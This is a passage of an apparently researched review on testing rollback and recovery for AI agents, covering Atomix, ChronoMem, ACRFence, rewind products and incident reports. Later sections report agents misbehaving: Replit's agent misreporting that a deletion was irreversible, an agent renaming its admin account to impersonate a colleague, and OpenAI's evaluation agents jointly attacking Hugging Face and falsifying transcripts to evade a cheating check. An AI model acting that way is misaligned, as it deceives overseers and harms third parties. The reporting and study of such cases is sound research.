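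*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing faults during compensation. Its system groups tool calls into transactions. It runs reversible calls at once, with a compensation ready, and holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the whole transaction succeeds. If the transaction fails, the system discards the held calls and compensates for the completed ones, starting with those that depend on others.

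The researchers gave GPT-4.1 customer-service tasks from a simulated shop and made tool calls fail at random, in up to 30 percent of cases. The faults came in five kinds:

- the call fails before it does anything
- the call takes effect, but the agent receives an error
- a compensation fails
- the same request arrives twice
- the call takes too long

After each run, an audit checked for leftover changes, duplicate effects and unfinished compensations. At the 30 percent fault rate, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly (57 percent). Six alternatives, including ordinary compensation and no protection, completed 0 to 7 percent cleanly. Restoring a saved state and replaying the work from there did about as well as Atomix, with 16 of 30.

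Atomix's 57 percent clean success rate comes from only 30 tasks, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 37 to 75 percent. A clean success requires the model to complete the task and the system to leave nothing behind. The 13 other tasks may include ordinary mistakes by the model, so 57 percent isn't the share of rollbacks that worked.

In a separate test of irreversible actions, Atomix held back all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. This depends on someone having labelled the email tool correctly, since Atomix would send an email immediately if the tool were labelled "reversible". Each tool needs a short declaration, 17 lines in one test, and Atomix adds only microseconds to each call.

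In the shop tasks, the faults affected tool calls while Atomix itself kept running. Mohammadi and colleagues used only unit tests, which examine small pieces of code separately, to check that Atomix doesn't repeat work after it crashes. Neither they nor Khan report killing the whole runtime in the middle of a compensation. At the accounts firm, such a crash could come just after the bank accepted the refund request but before the harness recorded it, and the restarted harness might then request a second refund.

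### Changes that someone else makes in between

Other people keep working between an agent's action and its rollback, so a test should include changes like theirs and check each one afterwards. For entry 2, a simulated clerk could make one of three changes before the firm restores the bank details.

| Clerk's change | Correct result of the rollback |
|---|---|
| Another supplier's address | Old bank details return and the new address stays |
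| The same supplier's address | Old bank details return and the new address stays |
| The same supplier's account number | The system stops and asks a person |

Restoring the whole table from a snapshot would fail all three cases. Restoring the supplier's whole row would pass only the first. The second case also catches systems that do not restore anything in a row that has changed.

*Tracking State Footprints* (2026) lists cancelling one agent's work without undoing another's as an unsolved problem in multi-agent systems. It proposes giving each task an identifier and passing it to every system the task touches, so that a coordinating program can find and reverse only that task's writes. The paper leaves open whether the program should reverse a whole task, a single tool call or something in between.

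Existing systems mostly avoid the problem. STRATUS uses a lock to let only one of its agents make changes at a time. The lock doesn't stop a human engineer from later editing the same resource, and that edit could disappear when STRATUS restores the recorded state. DeltaBox gives each branch of a search its own layer of files, so rolling back one branch doesn't affect the others. This works only because the branches don't share the files they change, whereas the clerk and the accounts agent use the same supplier table.

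Atomix comes closest to testing shared data. It records what each transaction reads and changes, and lets a transaction finish only when no earlier one can still affect the same data. If an earlier transaction has changed something that a later one read, the later one restarts. In tests with two, four and eight agents, the researchers looked for results that could not have occurred if the transactions had run one after another. For example, if two agents each add 50 euros to a balance of 100 and it ends at 150, one addition has overwritten the other. Atomix produced no such results when the researchers forced the agents to overlap.

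Atomix detects only changes made through its own software. It would miss a clerk's direct edit to the supplier table, and none of these papers reports a test of that case. This gap matters more to an ordinary firm than conflicts between agents, because people probably still edit most of its records using other programs.

### Using information that should be gone

Restoring the database does not stop the agent from using the forged account number if the number is still in its memory. Some agents keep facts in long-term memory across sessions, so rolling back the current conversation isn't enough.

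*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a new version of the agent's entire long-term memory every time the agent writes to it. This takes more storage than saving only the changes, but makes restoring quick. A pointer marks the active version, and after a rollback the agent can read only that version. Users can name the version they want or describe what they want undone. If they give a description, the system finds the right version by searching short summaries of the changes.

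The test of ChronoMem first exposes an agent to later information, then rolls its memory back. The agent must then answer questions and summarise the conversation as if the later updates had never happened. If a user said in March that she lived in Boston and in May that she had moved to New York, an agent restored to its April state should answer "Boston" when asked where she lives. ChronoMem gave more consistent answers than agents that relied on prompts or retrieval alone.

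The system can fail this test by choosing the wrong version from a vague request, or by choosing the right one and still using later facts. Su and colleagues evaluate the choice of version separately, which helps distinguish these failures. But they judge the agent by its answers and summaries, not by its tool calls. An agent might correctly state the old account number when asked and still copy the forged one from an old draft when making a payment.

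*AgentRewind* intentionally keeps some information from the failed attempt. The agent chooses which earlier point to return to, then writes a summary of what it learned, such as which explanations it has ruled out. The system adds this summary to the restored context so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistake. This useful feature would fail a test that required the agent to behave as if nothing had happened.

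After a rollback, the accounts agent should still have a record that the letter was forged, but not the account number in it. A tester can check this by using an account number that appears only in the forged letter. The tester rolls the agent back, asks it to continue with the invoice, and searches its context, memory and tool calls for that number. If the agent's own summary quotes the number, the rollback has put it back into the context.

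*Aborted but Not Forgotten* found that removed material can survive in the model's cache, which a text search does not cover. The tester should therefore clear the cache or start a new session, then repeat the task to see whether the behaviour changes.

### Checking that the log survives

Before a rollback, the tester gives an outside witness an anchor for the current log. Afterwards, the tester checks that the log still begins with the anchored entries and has new entries recording the rollback. A log that matches the anchor but doesn't record the rollback should also fail, because an auditor who found old bank details in the database could not tell from the log how they got there.

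The tester should also break the system on purpose by storing the log inside the snapshot for one run. The restored log will then be too short, and the test is faulty if it doesn't report this.

Zheng and colleagues provide the closest published evidence. Besides their Lean proofs, they ran 19 tests of the program that checks each request against the record of earlier authorizations. A restore leaves this record in place. Their work is strong evidence about a record inside a trusted runtime, but it doesn't cover an administrator who restores a whole disk, including the file that contains the log.

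Nobody appears to have published the basic experiment of restoring a complete agent system and comparing its log with a hash stored outside the system, even though it would need little more than a snapshot tool and that hash.

### Why task success does not show that the state was restored

Several of these papers measure whether the agent eventually completes its task. This is a reasonable way to judge whether rollback is useful, but it can't show that the rollback was correct. In the accounts case, the agent might correct the bank details after a failed rollback and pay the real supplier. A test that checks only whether the supplier received 4,200 euros would then pass, even though the forger could still have the first 4,200 euros and the agent's change to the configuration file could still be in place.

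| System | What it restores | What the main test measured | Result | Does it show restored state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | Files and program memory | Speed, with separate correctness checks | 1.86 ms per restore; all 61 file checks passed | Partly |
| STRATUS | Cloud resources | Whether the agent fixed the failure | At least 1.5 times the success rate of earlier agents | No |
| Atomix | Effects of tool calls | Task success with no leftover effects | 17 of 30 tasks at a 30% fault rate | Partly, mixed with task success |
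| AgentRewind | Context and workspace files | Task success and progress | Best of four strategies on 82 tasks | No |
| ChronoMem | Long-term memory | Answers and summaries after a rollback | Better than prompts or retrieval alone | Indirectly |

AgentRewind's test measures whether rollback helps agents complete tasks. Each of its 82 engineering tasks has a hidden list of requirements. When the agent submits its work, it learns only the first requirement it failed, and the run ends if it fails the same one five times in a row. Without rollback, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2 percent of the tasks and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 33.7 percent. With both models, AgentRewind did better than carrying on, starting again with notes from earlier attempts, or having another model review each action for safety.

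Its advantage could come from the restored files, the restored context, the summary of the failed attempt, or all three. A file the system failed to restore would lower the score only if a hidden requirement depended on it.

Task scores can also change when nothing is rolled back. Kang and colleagues' system blocks actions that lack an acceptable inverse, and it raised the average score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, four of six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. On shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Kang and colleagues say the scores do not separate the effect of finding an inverse from the effect of blocking more actions.

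The reverse error is to blame the rollback for every later failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Claude read each run once and judged that returning the agent's own state to the point just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it placed the fault in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. These numbers are rough because they rest on a single reading per run, but they suggest that an agent will often fail again even after a perfect restore. If the accounts agent's instructions tell it to accept new bank details by letter, restoring the old details will not stop it from accepting another forged letter.

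### What 300 clean restores show

Suppose the firm performs 300 restores and finds no mismatch. The failure rate may still be above zero. If each restore fails with probability p, and the restores are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1 percent of restores failed, the chance of 300 clean restores in a row would be 4.9 percent, and at any higher failure rate it would be lower. A firm whose 300 test restores all succeeded can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean restores gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

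| Restores without a mismatch | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One mismatch in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 percent. Atomix correctly held 500 emails, so the same method gives an upper limit of about 0.6 percent on how often it would wrongly send correctly labelled emails like those in the test.

The bound covers only cases like the ones sampled. If a clerk's edit came between the action and the rollback in 10 of the 300 restores, the bound for such cases is 26 percent. Restoring the same snapshot 300 times would be even less informative, because a rollback that handles one supplier's row correctly once will probably do so every time.

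The calculation also doesn't apply to DeltaBox's 61 checks, because engineers chose them to cover particular features and did not draw them at random from real use. Dong and colleagues' replays could have supplied a better sample. One comparison replayed 12 searches with an average of 27.8 restores each, or about 330 restores in total. If they had compared digests after every restore and found no mismatch, the limit would have been about 0.9 percent for coding work of that kind, or somewhat higher because restores within one search resemble each other.

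The bound also does not hold against an attacker, because someone who knows that the rollback fails for suppliers with two accounts will choose one of those suppliers every time.

### A test protocol for the accounts agent

The firm needs a test copy of its database and files, a simulated bank and a simulated mail server. The bank and the mail server keep their own records of every request, outside the harness's control. A witness holds the anchors. Each run then goes as follows:

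1. A program generates a random starting state, with different suppliers, settings and backups, and takes digests of the declared scope and of everything else.
2. The agent, or a script that repeats its recorded tool calls, carries out all five actions. The tester confirms that the expected data has changed and sends the witness an anchor.
3. The test adds a crash or a clerk's edit if the run calls for one.
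4. The harness restores the configuration file, the bank details and the backup. It requests a refund and emails a correction.
5. The tester compares the digests, the records of the bank and the mail server, and the log.
6. In runs that test old information, the agent then continues with the unpaid invoice.

Digests don't work for the email and the payment, so the test checks the records of the simulated bank and the mail server. In a run without a crash, the bank should show one payment and one refund, and the mail server should show one original message and one correction.

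| Check | What varies between runs | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Equal state | Suppliers, settings and files | Digests match inside and outside the scope, and the payment program reports the old account number |
| Inverse operations | Suppliers with no account, two accounts or an account number that already matches | The row returns to its original contents |
| Crashes | All 30 crash points | Never more than one payment or one refund, and unfinished work goes to a person |
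| Other users' changes | The three edits by the clerk | The clerk's edits survive, and a conflict stops the rollback |
| Old information | Wording of the follow-up task | The forged account number is in no tool call, memory or summary |
| Log | Restoring one row or the whole disk | The log extends the anchored entries and records both the actions and the rollback |

The protocol has six checks, each run 300 times, for a total of 1,800 runs. If each run lasts 30 seconds, the protocol takes 15 hours on one machine. A script can replace the model in every check except the one for old information, which tests the model's behaviour.

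The 300 crash runs include only ten at each crash point. Ten runs are enough to find a frequent fault, since they would miss one that occurs half the time only about once in a thousand sets of ten. They could easily miss a rare fault that depends on exact timing. The firm would need 9,000 runs, or about 75 hours, to get the 1 percent limit at each crash point separately. It could start with the points around the payment and the refund, where a mistake costs the most.

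The results apply only to the versions tested. The firm should repeat the scripted checks whenever it updates the harness, a tool or the database, and repeat the check for old information whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

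## What deployed frameworks and incidents show

Developers who build on agent frameworks often discover rollback faults without formal tests, when a tool runs twice or a customer receives the same email again. In the March 2026 paper that proposed ACRFence, Zheng and colleagues collected public reports of such faults in twelve frameworks.

### Repeated actions in twelve frameworks

The paper lists at least 45 reported issues. LangGraph has the most, with eight or more, while OpenHands and Vercel AI have one each. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that a resumed workflow can run its tools again and said this would be hard to fix in the current architecture. CrewAI users reported duplicate emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported that retries charged customers more than once. In Cursor, a coding tool, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

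Zheng and colleagues conclude that none of the twelve frameworks enforces exactly-once effects at the tool boundary, where a request leaves the framework for an outside service. With that guarantee, the accounts agent's payment would go through once, no matter how many times the harness restarted.

The paper does not explain how the researchers searched for reports or decided which to count. A popular framework attracts more bug reports, so the totals don't rank the frameworks by quality. Some of the faults are unrelated to rollback. In LiveKit, for example, tools can run twice because the software starts preparing a reply before it needs one. The list is good evidence that repeated actions are a common complaint, but it doesn't reliably show how often they happen.

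The researchers also ran an experiment using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. In all ten runs where they restored the agent to a point just before a payment, the bank received a second payment because the model wrote a new reference number. The ten runs without a restore produced no duplicates. With only ten trials, the true rate of duplicates after such a restore could be as low as 74 percent in this setup. The experiment also didn't measure how often an ordinary restore spans a payment.

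A restore can also bring back a used permission. If a manager gives an agent a one-time approval to delete one customer's data and the agent uses it, a restore can return the approval to the agent and erase its record of having used it. A simulated approval service that checked only the approval's signature accepted a used approval in both trials, while one that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Outside the laboratory, a user of Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing passwords and other secrets, reported in 2024 that a single-use token had reappeared after a snapshot restore and could not be revoked.

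### Replay or fork

ACRFence is a proposed component that would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally vary between runs, such as a reference number, and look at those that express the purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible outcomes:

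- If the call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without contacting the service again. The researchers call this a replay.
- If the call differs in substance, ACRFence blocks it and shows the earlier entry. The agent can continue only by explicitly starting a new branch, called a fork.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, ACRFence warns the agent before it makes the attempt.

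In the accounts case, a second request to pay the 4,200 euros would lead to a replay, even if it had a new reference. A payment to a different account would need a fork, which would at least make the change visible in the log.

The comparing model might also misclassify a second instalment as a repeat of the first, which would give the agent a receipt for a payment that never happened. If a crash occurred before the bank replied, the log would contain no response to replay.

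Nobody has measured how often such mistakes would occur. A comparison table by Wang and colleagues lists ACRFence as having a prototype, but Zheng and colleagues say they have not yet implemented it, and their experiments demonstrate only the problem it is meant to solve. They also warn that the comparing model could misclassify calls or be deliberately deceived.

### What rewind features save

Product documentation often describes the limits of a rewind feature clearly. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve systems and tested five. The products differ mainly in what they save.

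| Product | What it saves | When it saves | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | A workflow's messages, results and pending steps | After each step | Runs later steps again, including their tool calls |
| CrewAI | Task progress, outputs and the agents' memory | After each completed task, by default | Does not save the files the agents work on |
| Hermes | Project files | Before it writes a file or runs a command it recognises as destructive | Rewinds only the latest turn of the conversation |
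| Cline | Project files and task history | After file changes and terminal commands | Lets the user restore either one without the other |
| E2B | The files and memory of an isolated computing environment, including running programs | When the developer requests it | Restores nothing outside that environment |

Smaller restrictions can decide whether an action is reversible. Hermes skips any file larger than 10 megabytes, so it would have no copy of the backup that the accounts agent deleted in entry 5 unless the backup was within that limit. It also saves each folder at most once per turn of the conversation. If the agent edited the configuration file five times in one turn, the user could return to the version before the first edit but not to the versions between edits. By default, Hermes keeps only 20 saved versions per project.

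The most important limit on rollback is that rewinding a session cannot undo external side effects. According to Zheng and colleagues, Google explicitly warns of this in the documentation for its Agent Development Kit, but a user who sees only a rewind button may never read the warning.

Assistants that remember things between sessions have a related gap. *Always-On Agents* compared the public documentation of several such products, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude Code, but did not test them. Users can typically inspect, correct or delete what the assistant remembers, but they can rarely trace an outside action back to the memory that influenced it, or reverse that action. If the forged account number had entered such a memory, the firm could delete the number but would get no list of the payments that had relied on it.

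### Five ways a restored agent can go wrong

A product can restore everything it is supposed to and still leave the agent in a situation that no uninterrupted run could have produced. Wu and colleagues call the missing property "execution continuity", which requires that the agent's data, decisions and permissions after a restore fit together as they would have in one continuous run. They identify five ways a restore can break this property.

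| Failure | How it might affect the accounts agent | Test runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| The saved copy omits something the agent needs | The session returns to an earlier point, but the configuration file keeps its later edits | 1,166 of 1,735 (67%) |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The database again contains an unchecked account number, but the session still says that someone checked it | 489 (28%) |
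| The outside world has changed | The restored session contains an approval that the manager has since withdrawn | 198 (11%) |
| The agent acts differently the second time | The agent uses an approval for one invoice to pay another | 1,174 (68%) |
| An external effect has lost its record | The bank has sent the money, but the session shows the invoice as unpaid | 40 (2%) |

To obtain these figures, the researchers ran 347 tasks on each of the five products in the earlier table, using the model DeepSeek-V4. Most tasks involved command-line work, and others databases or a simulated household. For each run, they picked one saved point at random, restored it with the product's own mechanism and repeated the later steps where necessary. One run could show several failures.

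The percentages count mismatches, most of which would not have harmed anyone. The researchers defined security-relevant data broadly, as any data that could alter the task's outcome if changed. They reran the later steps three times to see whether the agent acted differently, and a different but equally good solution might count as a mismatch. The 68 percent figure therefore shows that restored agents are unpredictable, but not that two-thirds of restores are dangerous.

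The mismatches seem to be real. AI agents did the initial analysis, and the researchers then checked every case by hand. They found that 98.7 percent of the reported failures were correctly identified and that the analysis had missed very few. They also turned 30 of the findings into attacks, all of which succeeded. The attacks assumed that an attacker could supply instructions the agent would follow.

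The products failed in different ways. E2B had no failures of the first two kinds because it saves files and memory together, but the outside world had changed in 55 of its runs and the agent acted differently in 175. Hermes mixed data from different moments in 240 of its 347 runs, and Cline did so in 249 of 347, because both can restore files without fully restoring the conversation. LangGraph and CrewAI never mixed data this way, but LangGraph left out needed data in 300 runs and CrewAI in 328. The researchers caution against using these results to rank the products, because they save at different times. CrewAI, for example, had no conflicts with the outside world because it saved before the agent had relied on anything outside.

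Three demonstrations show what such mismatches can cause. A restored Hermes agent released software containing malware, relying on a security check of a cleaned version. A Cline agent set up mail forwarding on a real mailbox when the user had authorised it only for a test mailbox. A LangGraph agent made two payments on one approval. The attacker did not alter a snapshot or break the restore mechanism in any of these cases, so a signature on the snapshot would have verified each time.

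Vague wording in the saved session adds to the problem. The researchers found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the saved data, most often "now" and "current state". If the accounts agent's session contains "pay the supplier's current account", the restored agent has to look the account up again and may find a different number. The researchers recommend saving concrete values instead. For a payment, the harness could save the account number and the version of the supplier's row it came from.

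### Saving before or after the action

Lost records of external effects were rare in the main test because few of its tasks had external effects. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 workflows with external effects: 30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to outside resources. They interrupted each workflow after the action but before the saved state was updated, then resumed it from the latest saved point. They counted a failure if the agent repeated the action or skipped one that had not happened.

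| Order | Payments (30) | Messages (31) | Resource changes (35) | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, then save | 28 | 29 | 33 | 90 of 96 (94%) |
| Save, then act | 29 | 30 | 34 | 93 of 96 (97%) |

If an agent is interrupted after making a payment but before saving the record, it tends to repeat the payment. If it saves first and is interrupted before paying, the record lists the payment as complete although the money was never sent. The tests interrupted every run at the worst moment, so the high rates don't indicate how often a real crash would cause either problem.

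The result does not undermine LogAct's method of logging an intention first, because an intention with no logged outcome prompts the harness to check with the bank. In the second row of the table, the saved state wrongly marks the work as finished, so nothing prompts a check. Wu and colleagues recommend closing this gap with transactions, idempotency guarantees or a lasting record of external effects. All three need support from outside the agent's saved state.

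### What 27 works out of 435 can show

Research on recovery is limited but growing. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in 27 of them (6 percent), while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The share offering rollback rose from zero among works from before 2025 to 9.5 percent among those from 2026.

The 27 works include three kinds of rollback:

- Internal-state rollback returns a stored fact or memory to an earlier version. The accounts agent would again remember the supplier's old account number.
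- Workflow rollback compensates for the completed steps of an unfinished task, as a saga does.
- External-effect rollback tries to reverse something that has already happened outside the system, such as a payment.

The survey does not count these separately, but it describes external-effect rollback as rarer than the total suggests. Some of the 27 works only change what an agent remembers, which would not recover the 4,200 euros.

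The 6 percent is a share of the 435 works in the survey, so it doesn't show how many agent products offer rollback. The works include surveys, benchmarks and fourteen older foundational works, among them a 1972 psychology paper on types of human memory. Such works had no reason to include a rollback mechanism. But most of the survey's searches targeted work on recovery, permissions and deletion, which would tend to raise the share. The survey describes its collection as a map of the field, not a complete count.

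The count of 27 is uncertain. A second person independently classified 236 of the works, and the two reviewers agreed on only 11 of the 19 in which at least one of them found rollback. Even if the true total were twice as high, retrieval would still have received about five times as much attention as rollback. A more serious gap is that the survey found no work in its collection that reported how often recovery succeeded after data had been corrupted, or what resources it required.

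### Deletions, false names and invented answers

In July 2025, Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that nobody could restore the deleted database. A model can generate such a claim without checking which copies the platform keeps. Anyone in Lemkin's position should therefore ask the company that stores the data whether it can recover the database, and prevent the agent from changing anything else until the company answers.

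The successful restore shows that usable copies existed, but not that every record matched the original. To find any lost changes made between the last snapshot and the deletion, someone would have to compare the restored data with an outside record, such as customers' receipts.

A test run described by Wang and colleagues had a much better record but no recovery. The run comes from a benchmark that simulates a software company, and its full log of 201 events is public. An agent using Amazon's model Nova Pro had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. Logged in as an administrator, it changed its account's name to "Alex Turner" and then sent the question to a different colleague. It reported 81 times that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

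The log records exactly when the agent renamed the account, but nobody changed the name back. Rewinding the agent's session would not have restored the old name, because the name was stored in the company's chat system.

Investigators can misattribute a failure even when the log is complete. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs several others. In 26 runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Earlier labellers had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 26 runs. An investigator who looked only at the final answer could easily attribute the harness's text to a model.

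Claude read 95 failed runs for the same paper. In 72 percent of them, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of the 95 runs, but no response removed the faulty information. A log entry showing a mismatch in the bank details would help the accounts firm before the payment only if a program or person read it in time.

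### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face left far more evidence than investigators could read themselves. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents began to cooperate and attacked the platform. OpenAI invited staff from two AI safety organisations, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

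The investigators had two main sources: more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote along the way. With both, they could compare what an agent told others with what its transcript recorded.

METR concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Activity peaked on 11 July. The agents seemed mainly interested in how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, not in stealing the answers. The participant counts are based on messages and recorded actions, so they are probably more reliable than the conclusion about motive, which depends partly on the agents' own explanations.

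The records had several weaknesses:

- They did not capture a small fraction of the communication and activity. Some agents had also used other, less important message boards.
- The investigators had to reconstruct the timestamps in their charts, which may contain small errors.
- The volume of text forced them to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.
- Agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

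All the detected falsification was small in scale, but any undetected cases could not be counted. The falsification also made the transcripts wrong from the start, so an independent recorder of the programs that ran would have been more useful than a hash chain.

The agents falsified transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them and disqualify anyone who had cheated. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check. The falsification fits the prediction in Gans and Holden's model that an expected audit encourages concealment, and here the agents developed the idea without a planted instruction. But without a comparison group of agents that expected no check, the incident can't show how much the expectation contributed.

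In their second private report to OpenAI, the investigators noted gaps in the data, and OpenAI then gave them a more complete set of transcripts for the third visit. With these, they learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name. They still could not explain why so many agents stopped early on 12 July.

The investigation provides evidence about the record but little about recovery. It didn't cover OpenAI's planned repairs or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face can't determine whether every affected file has returned to its earlier state just from knowing that about 700 agents took part. To check, the company would need to compare its current systems with trusted copies from before the attack.

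### Who reports an incident

Case reports cover only failures that someone noticed and chose to publish, so they may overrepresent dramatic failures and miss easy recoveries and silent errors. If an agent deletes a file and the user restores it a minute later, the event probably never becomes a news story. Nobody can report a forged account number until someone discovers it.

Accounts of these incidents often come from people with a stake in them. Lemkin was the customer whose data disappeared, and Replit had its reputation to protect. OpenAI operated the agents that attacked Hugging Face and supplied the data for the investigation. It could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.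 It stands by its claims but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some editorial judgment calls.

One well-documented case can show that a failure is possible or disprove a general claim. The Replit incident, for example, disproves the claim that an agent always knows whether its own mistake is reversible. But even ten such cases would not show whether agents cause one irreversible loss in a thousand actions or one in a million, because nobody has counted the actions that went well.

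Surveys of businesses only partly fill this gap. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 79 percent of respondents had reversed an agent's action and 42 percent reported losing revenue because of agent failures. Kore.ai, which sells software for building agents, commissioned the survey. The 79 percent figure counts a firm that reversed one action all year the same as one that reverses actions every day, and it doesn't show whether the reversals worked.

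Companies that run agent platforms could produce better numbers from their own records. They could publish how many restores their customers performed and how many of those rolled back past a payment, an email or another external effect. For a random sample, they could also compare the agent's log with the recipient's records and report the number of duplicates.
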